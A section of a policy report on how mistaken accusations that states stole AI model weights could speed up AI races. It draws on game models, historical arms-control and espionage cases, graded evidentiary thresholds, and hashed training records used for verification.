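The spiral model describes how an innocent partner might react to a mistaken charge, while the deterrence model describes how a guilty one might react to a missed theft. An accuser can't pick the right model without knowing whether its partner is guilty, which is what it was trying to find out. The partner's reaction doesn't help much, since a thief and an innocent state would both deny the charge angrily.

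### From a broken pledge to a faster race

A charge can damage relations between two states without making either build AI faster. If one state retaliates by cutting off chip sales, for example, it may slow the other down. So each link between a mistaken charge and a faster race needs its own argument, but much of the recent writing on AI races assumes those links.

One argument is that a mistaken charge changes what each state expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. It should race if it thinks the other is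 more than 50% likely to race. A theft charge that raised its estimate of that likelihood from 30% to 60% would start a race neither side wanted.

This only works if the situation is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman derive the dilemma from the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care mostly about survival. They say they adopt these assumptions to criticise people who want to race, and do not argue for them. A state might also reasonably conclude that a rival that steals models is not investing much in building its own.

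Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead assumes that without monitoring, a country does best by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. In his model, an agreement to pause AI development holds only if each country can detect a secret advance in time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause because growing computing power would let a cheater catch up faster. In his main example, where cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1, the agreement can last until about month 19.

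Gan's model treats every report of cheating as true. A rough way to add mistaken charges is to suppose that false reports restart the race 5% of the time when both countries are complying. Cooperation would then be worth 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.425. With that value in Gan's formulas, each country would need 8.2 months to respond to a secret advance instead of 6.9, and the agreement would stop being sustainable about five months earlier. Cheating would become more tempting, and each country would also pay less for monitoring because the agreement might collapse anyway.

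His model supports the claim that mistaken charges shorten an agreement, but only after he adds the mistakes and their consequences by hand. He also chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument, and he says no evidence guides two of the most important ones. Even where cooperation is possible in his model, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so a loss of confidence could end the agreement.

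Mistaken charges can also undermine a pledge more slowly, by increasing secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a cycle that could affect any AI agreement that relies on monitoring. States worried about espionage share less data about their computing, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. That doubt leads others to demand more access, which increases the worry about espionage. A theft charge, true or false, would strengthen the original worry. It would also make it harder for innocent states to clear themselves later, because they would need inspections and training records to do so. In the pledge game, this could move two states towards the bottom row of the table, where false alarms are common and the pledge is worth little.

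Daley bases the cycle on the history of nuclear and biological arms control, and doesn't test it on AI. It seems plausible for a pledge that depends on inspections, but matters less for distillation, where the accuser's own account logs provide much of the evidence. A state that can't see how far its rival has got may prepare for the worst case and spend accordingly, though more secrecy doesn't necessarily mean more speed.

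A government that believes a rival is copying its country's models may also restrict open-weight releases. A charge of weight theft is a poor reason to do this, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, but officials may treat every way a rival learns from American models as one problem. They could also misjudge the benefit, which in Gan's model depends on how much the follower relies on the leader's knowledge. A follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Halving the rate at which that knowledge spreads extends this to 14.9 months. A follower equally far behind that relies entirely on its own research needs only 6 months, and the same restriction would not slow it.

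A leader that wrongly blamed theft for its rival's progress could think it had twice as much time as it did. It might relax, slowing the race for a while, then speed up in alarm when the rival kept advancing after the restrictions. Developers in the accused country might also stop publishing their weights if accusers kept using them as evidence, which would rule out the kind of public check that helped in the Solar Open dispute.

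Sabotage would be the most dangerous result. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a rival's data centres or chip factories if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Their argument is about a rival's lead, but a supposed theft of model weights could create the same fear overnight, because a thief who has the weights has the model. The attacker could also claim to be destroying stolen property. That justification would be weak even if the theft were real, because the thief could have hidden copies elsewhere.

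States have come close to using force against the wrong party after a computer intrusion. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Baliga and colleagues recount that investigators first blamed Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

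## What mistaken charges have cost in arms control and espionage cases

In the Abu Dhabi case, investigators found their mistake before anyone used force. Other mistaken charges have lasted most of a decade, led to the arrest of innocent people, or helped start a war. The best-documented cases between states come from arms control, and the ones closest to technology theft come from American prosecutions of scientists. Governments never withdrew some of these charges, so it isn't always clear how mistaken they were.

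### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing the limit from 1976, before either had ratified the treaty. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

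The evidence was seismic. Analysts calculate an explosion's magnitude from the waves recorded at distant stations, then convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that unusually hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, and analysts have to subtract a correction, called the bias, from Soviet magnitudes.

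Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions. With the bias included, it is

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − bias) − 4.95.

The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests after 1976 rose to about 6.2, and the estimated yield of such a test depends heavily on the bias:

| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
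| 0.20 (American government's figure from 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan) | 173 kilotons |
| 0.50 | 150 kilotons |

American seismologists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. When the Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well over the limit in 1976, the Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. A year later the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting. But according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

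The panel had in effect chosen to accept more mistaken charges in order to miss fewer violations. That might have been a reasonable choice for a president to make, but the panel built it into a geological constant, so anyone who read only the resulting yields could not see it.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet nuclear tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts measured American tests the same way, about as many appeared to break the limit. Some apparent violations are unavoidable, since about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure slightly above it.

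Some officials treated the uncertainty itself as evidence of guilt. In 1988 the director of the American arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that this was why "we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". Later that year, Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch the measurement of an American test with CORRTEX, an on-site method that the US government preferred to seismology. CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. An American ambassador said the test was clearly below the limit. That was quite possible, because the excess was within the method's normal error.

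In February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The seismologist Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, recalculated the yields and found every test at the main Soviet site up to mid-1988 consistent with compliance. However, he estimated five at between 157 and 170 kilotons, and his method could not rule out an excess of 10% or less. The evidence therefore refutes the charge of large violations but does not rule out small ones. The two countries had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

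The critics of the charge were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Evernden took part in its workshops. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and he and van der Vink favoured a complete test ban in their article. A statistical study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found a pattern consistent with compliance. It is better corroboration because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union.

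The limit survived the dispute, since neither side resumed larger tests. The clearest harm was the delay in ratification, which also held up the evidence that could have settled the matter. After ratification, each side was to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let analysts calibrate their formulas. The Senate put off ratification partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two governments exchanged data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates ratification to 11 December 1990.

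Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute also held back a complete ban on testing. That is harder to establish, because the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits, as they acknowledge, and would probably have found another objection.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and against soldiers and villagers in Cambodia. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a government scientist had called publishing the report behind the accusation "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the laboratory tests. A senior State Department official overruled the scientist two weeks before Haig spoke.

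*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes the main evidence. Refugees and soldiers described about 400 attacks, many with a yellow substance that fell like rain. They handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots, and laboratories reported trichothecenes, toxins made by fungi, in some samples from the alleged attack sites and victims.

In January 1982, four months after Haig's speech, a British defence scientist looked at one of the yellow samples under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials stood by the charge but changed their account of the weapon. At a press briefing that November, an Army intelligence analyst suggested that the pollen helped carry the toxins into the lungs and called it a "clever mixture".

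Evidence against that explanation soon emerged. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mix, even on a single leaf. A weapon made in the Soviet Union was unlikely to vary like that. When Meselson and his colleagues described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale bee expert, he recognised them as bee droppings. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai colleague saw wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. The bees flew too high to be seen easily from the ground. An American government team visited the next month, and its doctor and Hmong interpreter were caught in a similar shower.

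In 1977, Chinese scientists had published an explanation of a very similar case, in which people in Jiangsu province feared that aircraft were spraying them with yellow poison. The American government still never withdrew its charge. It repeated the charge in reports to Congress from 1984 to 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

The yellow samples were almost certainly bee droppings, but that doesn't explain the deaths refugees reported, or the powders and smoke of other colours that some described. Meselson and Robinson, who have been parties to the dispute from early on, attribute the casualties to disease, ordinary explosives and riot-control agents. They also argue that witnesses who mistook droppings for poison are unreliable about the rest. That goes a little far, since a witness could make that mistake and still have seen a real attack. Katz and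 Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed declassified evidence in 2007 and concluded that it "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, although they thought a definitive judgement impossible. Haig's physical evidence has largely collapsed, while the broader claim that some chemical attacks took place is unproven.

The harm from these charges is hard to measure. No treaty ended over yellow rain. By 1985, however, *Technology and politics*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed both yellow rain and the test-ban charges as alleged violations that had probably never happened. A government that has made weak charges may find it harder to persuade people when it later has good evidence.

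### Cases that a closer look settled

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed a complete test ban the year before, and American officials suspected a secret nuclear test. They asked Moscow to explain, and the suspicion reached the press within two weeks. Seismologists then placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. By early November, a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA had concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion. Correcting the mistake took less than three months, partly because stations outside American control had recorded the same waves. The main harm was some diplomatic embarrassment and an extra argument for people who thought the ban could not be verified.

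In August 1998, the press reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, and suspected that it would house a nuclear reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken the 1994 agreement under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. After months of negotiation, North Korea let American inspectors in, and in May 1999 they found unfinished, largely empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no such plant and was poorly suited to one.

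The suspicion had strained the 1994 agreement, and members of Congress had tried to withhold money for it. North Korea had also demanded payment for the visit, and Washington supplied food aid while denying that it was paying for access. Abandoning the agreement over an empty tunnel would have been much worse. But finding nothing at the site didn't rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere. North Korea also developed a way to enrich uranium for bombs, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant it had built in secret.

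The United States and Britain accused Saddam Hussein of hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding Iraq's nuclear programme, and invaded before inspectors had finished checking. The two countries' evidence included satellite images, intercepted conversations, and an Iraqi defector's story of mobile germ laboratories, which turned out to be invented. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

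The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in autumn 2004 that the country had no stockpiles of such weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam had wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons, which helps explain why a government innocent of this charge behaved as if it were guilty. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in the war. Over 100,000 Iraqi civilians were killed in the war and the violence that followed, according to counts based largely on press reports. The mistaken charge was the main public reason for the invasion, though not the only reason.

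### Scientists accused of helping China

In May 2015, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Prosecutors said he had sent colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films, despite agreeing to keep it confidential. He faced up to 80 years in prison. Other specialists, including one of the heater's inventors, then explained that the diagrams he had sent showed a different device. An expert could have caught the mistake before the arrest, but prosecutors didn't drop the charges until September, about four months later. By then Xi had lost his post as interim head of his department and had run up large legal bills.

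In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding his ties to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant and with failing to report a foreign bank account. They dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that the application hadn't required him to disclose those ties. The charges did not include stealing technology, although he was arrested under a programme that most people associated with theft.

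That programme was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It also produced many cases about what academics had disclosed on grant forms. Some of its charges were sound. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation and others. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said his review had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases together had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

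The best-known attempt to measure the wider damage is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, PNAS, 2023), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

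Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' careers through the affiliations listed on their papers. They estimated that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left the country between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from about 900 to about 2,600, and the share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%.

Mistaken charges account for only part of this, and nobody knows how much. An organisation that campaigns for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many other scientists felt unsafe or had thought about leaving. Departures were already rising before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. The pandemic and tighter visa rules may also have pushed people out. Sound prosecutions can frighten innocent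 people too, so the initiative's errors don't explain all of its effect. The survey is good evidence of widespread fear among the people who answered it, but much weaker evidence of how many scientists the United States lost because of cases like Xi's and Chen's.

### The cost of missing a violation

*Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992), a commentary on investigating biological weapons, warns that if investigators demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, some violators "will literally get away with murder". Iraq was wrongly accused in 2003, but it had earlier escaped blame for real violations because investigators demanded too much proof.

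Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no problems. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly building several kinds of equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at a complex the agency had been visiting. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, he might have had a bomb within a few years. This failure contributed to the mistaken assessment of 2002. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq in 1991 were determined not to do so again, and by 2002 many treated missing evidence as a sign of better concealment.

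The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes presented as civilian drug research centres. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the matter publicly in 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found that explanation plausible, including Meselson, who was right about the bees in the yellow rain case. In 1989 a defector described the wider programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Meselson led a team that showed the victims had been directly downwind of the plant.

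The Soviet programme shows that a state can keep a very large violation secret for well over a decade. The SIPRI chapter had called it "almost inconceivable" that either superpower could hide a violation large enough to give it a major military advantage, because the effort would take many years and involve too many people. But that chapter was about nuclear missiles, and germs are much easier to hide. Stolen weights would be even easier to hide, since a few people could run the model on ordinary servers.

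Critics in the Reagan years concluded from Soviet behaviour that Washington was too slow to accuse Moscow of violations. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1987 that Moscow faced almost no political or military consequences for breaking agreements, while trade and credit continued and arms talks delayed American weapons. Most evidence was sketchy, and analysts hesitated to call something a violation without proof that satellites were unlikely to provide. Other critics, whom SIPRI quotes, thought Moscow deliberately kept each violation ambiguous enough for Washington to explain away. If they were right, a strict threshold for accusations lets some violators escape and also helps violators work out how ambiguous they need to be.

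The critics had one very good example, the large radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in the early 1980s. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edges of a country and facing outwards, and Krasnoyarsk was hundreds of miles from the nearest border. American intelligence missed the radar for about 18 months. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking satellites, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

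The same critics were much less careful about weaker evidence. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit as established fact, which later analysis did not support. Satellites could photograph the radar, so even a government that required strong evidence could have accused Moscow as soon as it had the pictures. Accepting weaker evidence would have added little to that case and would have encouraged more charges like the ones about test yields. The critics' point about penalties is stronger, because a government that does nothing about a proven violation gives up deterrence without protecting anyone innocent.

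### How far these cases apply to AI

These cases can't show whether false accusations are more common than missed violations, because historians know only about the mistaken charges and secret programmes that somebody has exposed. The sample is also heavily American, partly because the United States publishes its accusations and later releases some of the evidence. The harm from mistaken charges varies too much for an average to be useful. A suspicion about a tremor caused a few awkward weeks, while the charge against Iraq helped to justify an invasion.

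The test-ban dispute is probably the closest technical parallel. The Nevada formula worked well for the explosions it was derived from but gave wrong results for explosions in different rock, much as a provenance test can give wrong results for a model unlike its reference models. The Office of Technology Assessment weakened the charge by measuring American tests the same way. Ko skipped this kind of check before he accused Upstage.

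The parallel is weaker when it comes to clearing the accused. Inspectors could walk through the tunnels at Kumchang-ri in a few days and see that there was no reactor. Inspectors in a data centre might find stolen weights, but finding none would prove little because copies are so easy to hide. Outsiders would also have no physical evidence to examine, as they had with the spotted leaves in the yellow rain case, so a mistaken charge of weight theft against a secretive state might last longer than that charge did.

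The prosecutions are most relevant to cases where investigators suspect an insider. An engineer who has legitimate access to a model's weights, and who has family or colleagues in China, is in much the same position as Xi was, and other engineers with similar ties would be watching the case. Xi could clear himself because the diagrams still existed and specialists could read them. An engineer accused of copying weights would need logs showing what left the company's network, and probably only the accusing company would have them.

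## Matching the standard of proof to the response

The harm from a mistaken suspicion depends heavily on what the accuser does about it. American officials were wrong about both the tunnels at Kumchang-ri and Iraq's weapons, but the first suspicion led to an inspection and the second to an invasion. The rule for a single suspicion allowed only a public charge or silence, but an accuser usually has milder options, which weaker evidence can justify.

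### A threshold for each response

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several responses to evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive. The verifier can ask for clarification, then look harder at the organisation or facility, then seek more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it can demand that the other side switch off computing clusters during the investigation. It can also impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't avoid punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

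Their working paper is about how states use large numbers of AI chips, and it doesn't quantify the evidence that each response needs. For theft, an accuser could apply the earlier formula, F / (F + M), to each response separately, where F is the loss from taking that step against an innocent party and M is the loss from not taking it against a thief.

| Response | Evidence that might suffice | Cost if the suspect is innocent | Assumed F/M | Probability of theft needed |
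|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten security | One unexplained data transfer | Money and inconvenience | 1/19 | 5% |
| Ask privately | An alarm from one decent test | Some embarrassment | 1/4 | 20% |
| Call a technical consultation | A better test, or a second kind of evidence | Staff time; some secrets at risk | 1 | 50% |
| Accuse in public | Independent evidence that outsiders can check | Lost customers, retaliation | 9 | 90% |
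| Impose sanctions | The same, plus proof of who was responsible | Damage to the suspect and its customers | 19 | 95% |
| Withdraw from the pledge | Proof that the government took part | Years of lost cooperation | 49 | 98% |

The private question and the consultation come from Baker and colleagues and from American and Soviet practice in the 1970s. SIPRI argued in 1985 that consultation should run its full course before anyone makes an accusation. Companies and governments already take the other steps, but the order of all six for model theft is an inference, and the ratios are invented. A government that thought sanctions were easy to reverse would choose a lower figure for them.

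In the earlier example, with a 5% prior, an alarm from the weaker test left the accuser 46% sure. On these figures, that justifies a private question but not a consultation. An alarm from the better test left the accuser 81% sure, which justifies a consultation but not a public charge.

The milder steps also raise the threshold for the harsher ones, because M depends on what the accuser would do otherwise. A public charge may prevent a lot of harm if the accuser would otherwise stay silent, but if a consultation is already under way, the charge prevents only the harm that the consultation can't.

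Each step also implies a different claim. Tightening security for everyone accuses nobody. If a company suspends only the engineer with relatives in China, it has already accused that engineer. A public charge names a culprit, so the accuser needs evidence both that the weights were stolen and of who stole them. Withdrawing from a pledge between states makes sense only if the other government took part in the theft or knowingly supported it.

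Asking privately can warn a thief, who may then delete evidence. The accuser should therefore secure its own logs before making contact, then begin by asking the suspect to preserve its training records. Some thieves will delete them anyway, but a thief that still has its records would probably also delete them on hearing a public accusation, so asking privately loses little evidence compared with accusing publicly.

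### What courts and governments already ask for

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, demands stronger proof of graver charges. In 1946 two British warships struck mines off Albania. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. In its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, the Court said that a charge this grave required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided. It still held Albania responsible on the lesser ground that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge and it had warned no one.

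Britain could not freely gather evidence on Albanian territory, so the Court let it rely more on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court did not require Albania to prove its innocence. An AI developer that can't see a rival's training records is in a similar position to Britain.

The Court drew a similar distinction in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It required fully conclusive evidence to find that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation to find that Serbia had failed to prevent it. It rejected the first charge and upheld the second for the massacre at Srebrenica.

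The *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 shows that evidence can justify one response and be too weak for another. In April 1988 an American frigate hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms. Its main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The International Court of Justice called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept that the attack was self-defence. The same evidence would have been ample reason to ask Iran for an explanation.

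These standards apply to states arguing before the Court, not to accusations made elsewhere, such as in a minister's speech. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, said accusations that a state organised wrongful acts using computers should be substantiated. It added that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government. The group's statement isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it.

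American and British officials have denied that international law requires a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyber attack. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, took this position in 2016, and Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, did so in 2018.

Governments usually announce a conclusion, say how confident they are, and publish part of the evidence. In February 2018 Britain said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for the destructive NotPetya cyberattack, a phrase that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities of about 95% or more. American officials use labels such as "likely violation" and "highly probable violation" in their arms control compliance reports when the evidence or the treaty's wording is unclear (Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

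Confidence labels help only if people remember them. The Reagan administration called Soviet breaches of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests "likely", and its supporters soon wrote about them as established fact. A government that is 70% sure of an accusation should expect its audience to treat it as certain, which is a good reason to keep such a suspicion private.

Sanctions can come years before the public sees detailed evidence, as they did after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month, citing similar code and internet addresses, and said it had to withhold some evidence to protect sources. Some security researchers were unconvinced. The United States imposed sanctions in January 2015 but did not publish a detailed account until September 2018, in a criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer. The complaint made the charge much more convincing,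 but until then outsiders had to take a large part of it on trust.

### How Washington and Moscow handled ambiguous evidence

The best-documented attempt to resolve suspicions in private is the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1972 to deal with questions about SALT I, their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and under its rules the proceedings stayed private unless both sides' commissioners agreed to publish them.

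Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, thought this privacy was essential. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he testified that it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding there had been a violation. The rule did not bind the governments themselves, so Washington could still go public.

By 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance issues and the Soviet Union five. They ended in quite different ways:

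- **New silos.** In 1973 American intelligence saw the Soviets building extra missile silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. Moscow said that they were launch-control centres. Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.
- **An air-defence radar.** In 1973 and 1974 the Soviets appeared to use a radar to track ballistic missiles, possibly to develop a banned defence. They denied this and said that the treaty allowed such radars for range safety. Shortly after the United States raised the issue, the activity stopped.
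- **Late dismantling.** By early 1976 the Soviets should have dismantled 51 old launchers but had not finished 41 of them. They admitted this before the United States could raise it, and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had caught up.
- **Covers over American silos.** The Soviets complained about shelters of about 2,700 square feet that hid work on Minuteman missile silos. Washington said that the shelters only kept out the weather. It still cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

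The radar case is probably the most useful for AI. The two governments never agreed on what the radar had been doing, but the activity ended, which was what the United States most needed. A laboratory that received a private question about suspicious accounts might likewise close them without admitting anything. The American shelters show that a party that considers itself innocent may also change its behaviour if it doesn't have to confess.

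Critics thought the commission was too slow and too forgiving. Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, wrote that three questions had taken seven, three, and two and a half years to resolve, and that every significant question had ended with the United States accepting a Soviet violation or circumvention. Humphrey was a senator campaigning against the next treaty, SALT II. The Heritage Foundation also listed faith in the commission among the assumptions it believed had proved false.

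The complaint about delay is fair. American intelligence had seen the silos in 1973, but the United States did not raise compliance questions in the commission until a special session in early 1975. Graybeal himself said that delay adds to suspicion and could encourage the Soviets to test American resolve. A pledge on AI could set deadlines, such as two weeks to answer a private question and two months for a consultation, and tighter security would not have to wait for either.

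The claim that the United States always gave in is harder to accept. Humphrey's main example was the SS-19, a Soviet missile much bigger than the one it replaced. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on how big a heavy missile was. The United States had stated its own definition, and the Soviets had rejected it. More evidence about the SS-19 could not have settled the disagreement over the definition. A no-theft pledge that doesn't say whether it covers distillation would lead to the same kind of argument.

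The commission also needed governments that wanted it to work. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the first Reagan administration played down the commission's role, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the commission to resolve them. SIPRI similarly argued that once a government makes a formal charge, the matter moves beyond technical experts to diplomats or even soldiers. A public charge therefore reduces the accuser's chance to learn more in private.

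Raising a suspicion can also reveal the accuser's source. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising a compliance issue and defending its position. He was defending a process whose American side he had run, but a private forum does make the problem easier. The accuser can give the suspect a date and a server to check without saying whether the lead came from an informant or an intercepted message. If only one person could have known the date, however, giving it would expose the source, and a government may have to choose between protecting the source and making the accusation.

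Publishing the thresholds may also show a thief how much it can take without being accused. Graybeal warned that if a treaty defines a banned test too precisely, the other side can design a test just outside the definition. He also thought that Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence was one of the best deterrents to cheating. So a pledge could publicly define theft and specify what follows from proof of it, while each state kept its detection methods secret.

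A thief that stays just below the threshold for a public charge would still face private questions and better security. The accuser can also combine evidence from several incidents. Three incidents that are each five times as likely if the suspect is a thief have a combined likelihood ratio of 125, but only if an innocent explanation of one wouldn't also explain the others. The apparent Soviet breaches of the 150-kiloton limit didn't meet this condition, because one mistaken correction had inflated all the estimates.

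### Records that a suspect can't invent later

The United States could watch the Soviet silos by satellite while the diplomats talked. An AI developer usually can't observe a rival's training, so a consultation about theft would depend much more on records the suspect supplies. Upstage cleared up most of the suspicion about Solar Open by showing its logs, but a dishonest company could fabricate convincing logs after hearing the accusation.

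A developer can guard against this suspicion by depositing cryptographic hashes of its records before anyone accuses it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. During training, the developer would hash its random starting weights, checkpoints and lists of its data, then deposit the hashes with an outside body that records the date. If someone accused it later, it would give the files to an examiner, who would recalculate the hashes and compare them with the deposited ones. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar system for monitoring whole data centres.

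Dated hashes would also help establish who copied whom, which a comparison of weights leaves open. If the accuser deposited a hash of the shared weights in March and the suspect's earliest record of them dates from June, the suspect can't be the original source.

A hash shows that a file existed on a certain date, but not that its contents are genuine. The examiner would also have to repeat some of the training, starting from one checkpoint and using the listed data to see whether it arrives at the next. Suppose a thief submits a record with 1,000 stretches of training between checkpoints, 200 of them fake. An examiner that repeats 20 stretches at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one fake. If the thief instead trains honestly for a while and then swaps in the stolen weights, only one stretch is fake, and the chance falls to 2%. But the weights would change abruptly at the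 swap, so the examiner should also measure the change between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which takes far less computing power than repeating the training.

Some of this already works on a small scale. Baker and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Choi and others that demonstrated a way to check a neural network's "training transcript". They also list unsolved problems, including how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial repeat of the training. Repeated runs can also differ slightly because of rounding, so the examiner has to know how much difference is normal.

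### An examiner who keeps both sides' secrets

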